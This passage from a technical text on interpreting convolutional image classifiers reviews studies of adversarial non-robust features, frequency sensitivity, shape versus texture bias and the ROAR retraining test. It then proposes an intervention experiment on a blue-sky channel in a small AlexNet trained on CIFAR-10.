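The selected pixels also rarely worked for other networks trained on whole photographs. One ResNet18 classified its own selections with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18 got only 25.8% of them right, and a ResNet20 and a VGG16 got 29.2% and 27.5%. Much of what the search finds is therefore specific to one network. The same is true of activation maximisation, but the search can only delete pixels from a real photograph.

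Networks trained with a random fifth of the pixels masked needed larger sets of pixels to make a confident prediction. They also did better on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test set with added noise, blur and other corruptions. The ResNet20's accuracy rose from 69% to 75% on CIFAR-10-C but fell by 1.5 percentage points on ordinary images. The small AlexNet was trained without masking, so it too may make confident predictions from very small sets of pixels.

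### Labels that match only invisible patterns

An adversarial example is an image with a change too small for people to notice that makes a network give the wrong answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that such changes often exploit real patterns in the photographs. They define a feature f as a number computed from the image, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robust if

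$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\ y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]>0$$

where δ ranges over all the changes small enough to count as invisible. Suppose such a change can shift any feature by up to 0.5. A feature with an average of 0.8 remains useful, since the worst case is 0.3. One with an average of 0.3 drops to −0.2 and then points to the wrong class. It is useful but non-robust.

To test whether networks learn features of the second kind, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which nothing else matched the labels:

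1. Take a CIFAR-10 photograph, such as a frog, and choose another class, such as "horse".
2. Change the pixels very slightly until a trained network classifies the photograph as a horse.
3. Label the result "horse", although it still looks like a frog.
4. Repeat this for the whole training set, train a new network on it, and test that network on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

When the new classes were chosen at random, the new network correctly classified 63.3% of ordinary test photographs, compared with 95.3% after normal training. A little of this accuracy could come from visible features, because the alterations may slightly strengthen those associated with the new class.

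A stricter version rules this out by giving every image in a class the same wrong label. If every frog in the training set is labeled "horse", a network that relies on how frogs look will call an ordinary frog a horse. The new network still classified 43.7% of test photographs correctly, which it can only have done by using the faint patterns, even though visible features also predicted the training labels.

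The patterns changed the first network's answers and helped a second network classify unaltered photographs. The first network must therefore respond to something that occurs in ordinary photographs and correlates with their classes. How much of its usual accuracy comes from such patterns is unknown, because the second network was forced to learn from them.

Ilyas and colleagues also report that some architectures learned more from the altered images than others, and that adversarial examples transferred more easily to the architectures that learned more. The small AlexNet may therefore not learn these patterns as well as a ResNet-50. The experiment would be easy to repeat with the AlexNet, but the images should be altered after they are cropped and their contrast is rescaled.

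A single adversarial example is weaker evidence of a feature, because it may only exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples adversarial bugs and separates them from examples that use non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues accept that both kinds exist. To tell them apart, we can train a second network on the altered images and see whether it learns anything that helps it classify ordinary ones.

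### Coarse and fine detail

We can describe any image as a sum of waves, from broad gradations of colour (low frequencies) to patterns that alternate from pixel to pixel (high frequencies). In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) added one wave at a time to 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images and measured the error of a Wide ResNet-28-10, a residual network with many channels. Every wave had a norm of 4, which in a 32 by 32 image is a typical change of 0.125 in each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

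The normally trained network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. These errors don't establish that it relies on fine detail. Photographs contain little at high frequencies, so a wave of fixed strength is a much larger disturbance there. A network may also respond badly to a strong pattern of fine stripes without using faint ones in ordinary photographs.

Removing frequencies is a better test. Yin and colleagues trained one network on images with only the lowest 225 of the 1,024 frequencies, which removes stripes that repeat more often than about every four and a half pixels. They trained another on images without the lowest frequencies. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of these two networks and three networks without a filter on ordinary and corrupted test images.

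| Training | Ordinary images | Gaussian blur | Shot noise | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 96.3 | 72.7 | 67.7 | 90.0 |
| With random noise added | 93.7 | 79.1 | 92.3 | 71.9 |
| Adversarial | 87.3 | 82.1 | 82.8 | 72.6 |
| Low frequencies only | 92.4 | 89.3 | 74.5 | 81.9 |
| Lowest frequencies removed | 93.8 | 64.5 | 53.7 | 88.1 |

A network that had to learn from coarse structure reached 92.4% accuracy. The normally trained network fell to 72.7% on blurred images, so it probably relied on fine detail it didn't need. Training with noise and adversarial training both reduced this reliance, but they also lowered accuracy on images with fog, which mainly affects low frequencies.

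The last row is weaker evidence about fine detail than it seems. By the paper's definition, that filter removes only 63 of the 1,024 frequencies, so it leaves most of the coarse structure in the image.

*Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) found that the frequencies a network is sensitive to depend on the dataset, the training method and the architecture. Of these three, the small AlexNet shares only the dataset with Yin and colleagues' networks. Its 5-pixel filters and overlapping pooling windows might make it less sensitive to the finest patterns than a network with 3-pixel filters.

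### Shape or texture?

Knowing which frequencies a network uses doesn't tell us whether it recognises a frog by its outline or its skin. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this with images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. In their best-known example, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classifies a cat with an elephant's skin as "Indian elephant" with a probability of 63.9%, and no kind of cat appears among its top three answers. People usually classify such images by shape. The researchers conclude that networks trained on ImageNet have a strong bias towards texture, although a ResNet-50 trained on images with misleading textures learned to use shape.

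The usual score for this test is

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}}+N_{\text{texture}}}$$

where the two counts are the images that the network assigns to the shape's class and to the texture's class. If it gives the shape's class for 150 out of 1,000 images, the texture's class for 450 and some other class for 400, its shape bias is 25%. The 400 failures don't count, so a network that almost always fails can have the same score.

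Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute both the test and its conclusion. The texture in these images includes colours and pieces of outline. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) also shows examples in which shape information has leaked into the texture. The texture also fills the background, so it covers far more of the image than the object does. Participants in the original study answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have prompted them to think of shape.

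Burgert and colleagues instead suppress one property at a time and measure how much accuracy remains. They break up overall shape by cutting the image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and a 6 by 6 grid breaks up local shape as well. They reduce texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but preserves strong edges, and remove colour by converting the image to grey. They tested 20 people and a dozen networks on 800 ImageNet photographs in 16 categories. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the unaltered images.

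| | Overall shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5 | 21.7 | 76.1 | 85.9 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |

Every network lost the most accuracy when the pieces were small, so Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape. The two versions of ResNet50 differ only in training, which suggests that this reliance isn't built into the architecture.

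The comparison between shape and texture is less reliable because the alterations differ in strength. By the researchers' measurements, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. A network that relied on both equally would therefore lose more accuracy on the shuffled images. The researchers also acknowledge that shuffling creates new edges between the pieces. Still, their results show that ResNet50 can classify images without much of their fine texture, which is hard to reconcile with a strong form of the texture account.

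Neither study settles the question for a CIFAR-10 network. CIFAR-10 photographs have so few pixels that texture and local shape are hard to separate. The test would also need a coarser grid, such as 2 by 2 or 4 by 4, because a 6 by 6 grid divides a 28-pixel crop into pieces less than 5 pixels wide, smaller than a first-layer filter. The small AlexNet's fully connected layers have separate weights for each position, so moving an intact wheel to another corner could lower the automobile score. Shifting the whole photograph by a few pixels would give a rough measure of how much position alone affects the score.

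*Shape or Texture* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021) reports that convolutional networks encode shape information largely in their last few layers. Finding this information in a network doesn't show that the network relies on it, because a network can encode an object's outline and still classify the object by its surface.

### Enough for a prediction, or used in ordinary photographs?

Several of these experiments show that a pattern is sufficient for the network to give the right answer when little else is present, but the network may not use that pattern when the rest of the photograph is there.

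Suppose the airplane score depends on blue sky and wings, each worth 3 points, and the highest score for any other class is always 2. One network adds the two values to get the airplane score, while another takes the larger value.

| Image | Score in the first network (sum) | Score in the second network (larger) |
|---|---|---|
| Sky and wings | 6 | 3 |
| Sky only | 3 | 3 |
| Wings only | 3 | 3 |

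Both networks classify an image of sky alone as "airplane". But removing the sky from an ordinary airplane photograph lowers the first network's "airplane" score by 3 and leaves the second's unchanged. Both networks still classify the photograph as "airplane" without the sky, so we have to compare scores rather than accuracy to see the difference.

The pixels Carter and colleagues selected are sufficient in this sense. To test whether a network uses them in whole photographs, we could alter only those 51 pixels, 5% of the image, and see whether the score falls further than when we alter 51 random ones. Burgert and colleagues remove one property from a complete photograph, which is closer to a test of use. But the altered photograph may confuse the network for reasons unrelated to the missing property.

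### Retraining on the altered images

A network may fail on a photograph with most of its pixels missing simply because it never saw such images in training. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the values in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.5%. The damaged photographs therefore still contained most of the information, and the first network had failed because they were unfamiliar. Carter and colleagues' experiment with random pixels showed the same effect on CIFAR-10, where accuracy was 10% before retraining and at least 50% after it.

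Hooker and colleagues turned this into a test of saliency maps called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They removed the pixels that a map ranked highest from every training and test image, trained new networks from scratch and measured their accuracy. A better map should cause a larger drop in accuracy. They compared each method with a random ranking and a simple edge detector, and trained five networks for every setting.

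Plain gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients all did worse than the random ranking. Averaging the maps for 15 noisy copies of an image didn't help, but squaring the values before averaging, or taking their variance, produced maps far better than random. Plain gradients pass Adebayo and colleagues' test because they depend on the network's weights, but they don't pick out the pixels whose information is hardest to replace.

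Two studies ran ROAR on CIFAR-10 with similar results. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), accuracy held steady until 70% of the pixels had been removed in the order given by integrated gradients or guided backpropagation. Grad-CAM was among the best methods. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019), which used a small VGG, also found that Grad-CAM did well and integrated gradients did badly.

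Grad-CAM's success may come partly from its smooth maps. A network can guess the values of scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, but removing a solid block leaves no nearby pixels to guess from. In the first of these studies, smoothing the maps from the study's own method made it do about as well as Grad-CAM. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also finds that ROAR consistently favours blurry maps. In the small AlexNet, Grad-CAM's 7 by 7 map would have this advantage even if it were inaccurate.

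Retraining can also add information. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the new network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue. For instance, if a map always outlines the object, the removed region is the object's silhouette.

A more basic limit is that ROAR tests retrained networks instead of the original one. *GANMEX* (2020) describes it as more of a measure of which features are important in the dataset. For example, a small AlexNet might recognise airplanes only by blue sky. If we remove the sky from every photograph and retrain, the new network will learn to recognise wings, and accuracy may hardly fall. Hooker and colleagues accept that redundancy can hide a feature's importance in this way. Retraining therefore shows what a network could do without a feature, but we have to test the original network to find out whether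 it uses that feature.

### Does a blue-sky channel drive "airplane"?

Suppose the patches that most excite one of the 64 channels in the small AlexNet's second layer show blue sky. Carter and colleagues remark that blue sky suggests an airplane, a ship or a bird, so a feature that detects it would be useful for classification. We suspect that blue sky excites the channel and that the channel then raises the airplane score relative to the other scores. We can test both claims with two interventions.

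We choose perhaps 200 test photographs of airplanes against blue sky that the network classifies correctly, and outline the sky by hand. The first intervention changes the sky from blue to sunset orange while preserving the brightness of every pixel. We do this after preprocessing so that the rest of the photograph stays the same. The second intervention ablates the channel. For each photograph, we record the airplane score minus the highest other score with neither intervention, with each one alone, and with both.

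The table shows six possible results, with invented numbers.

| Neither | Sky recoloured | Channel off | Both | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | The sky's colour matters, and its effect depends on the channel |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | The colour matters, but through other channels |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | The channel matters, but for something other than the colour |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | Both matter, independently of each other |
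| 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | Either one can make up for the loss of the other |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | Neither matters in these photographs |

The first row matches the hypothesis but could have another explanation. The channel might respond to smooth surfaces of any colour, and the later layers might raise the airplane score only when this channel and a separate blue one are both active. Removing either would then have the same effect as removing both. To rule this out, we check whether the channel's activation falls when the sky turns orange, which would show that the channel responds to the colour.

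Real results will usually fall between the cases described in the rows. For example, if recolouring lowers the margin by 2 with the channel on and by 0.5 with it off, about three quarters of that effect depends on the channel.

Ablation is also imprecise because it removes the channel's entire response, including any response to the airplane itself. A more precise test runs the original photograph through the network but replaces this one channel's map with the map it produces for the recoloured photograph. Any fall in the margin is due to the sky's effect on this channel alone. We can also do the reverse by giving the network the recoloured photograph and restoring the channel's original map. If the margin recovers, this channel is enough to carry the effect.

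Each step needs a comparison. Changing the sky to a slightly different blue should have little effect, and if it lowers the margin as much as orange does, the editing itself is probably the cause. Recolouring an equal area of ground shows whether any change of colour would lower it as much. Since the layer has only 64 channels, we can repeat the ablation with each of the other 63 and see where the suspected channel ranks.

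We should also look at all ten class scores. If the airplane, bird and ship scores fall together, the channel supports every class that often appears against the sky, and "drives airplane" is too narrow a description. Another test is to change the grey sky in a photograph of a bird to blue. If the airplane score rises more than the bird score, the channel may be responsible for some of the network's mistakes.

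Orange skies may be rare in the training set, so some of the fall could come from unfamiliarity. Retraining wouldn't solve this, because the new network might have no blue-sky channel. A better check is to use unedited photographs. If the hypothesis is right, airplanes under naturally grey or orange skies should activate the channel less and have smaller margins than airplanes under blue skies, and switching the channel off should reduce the difference in margins.
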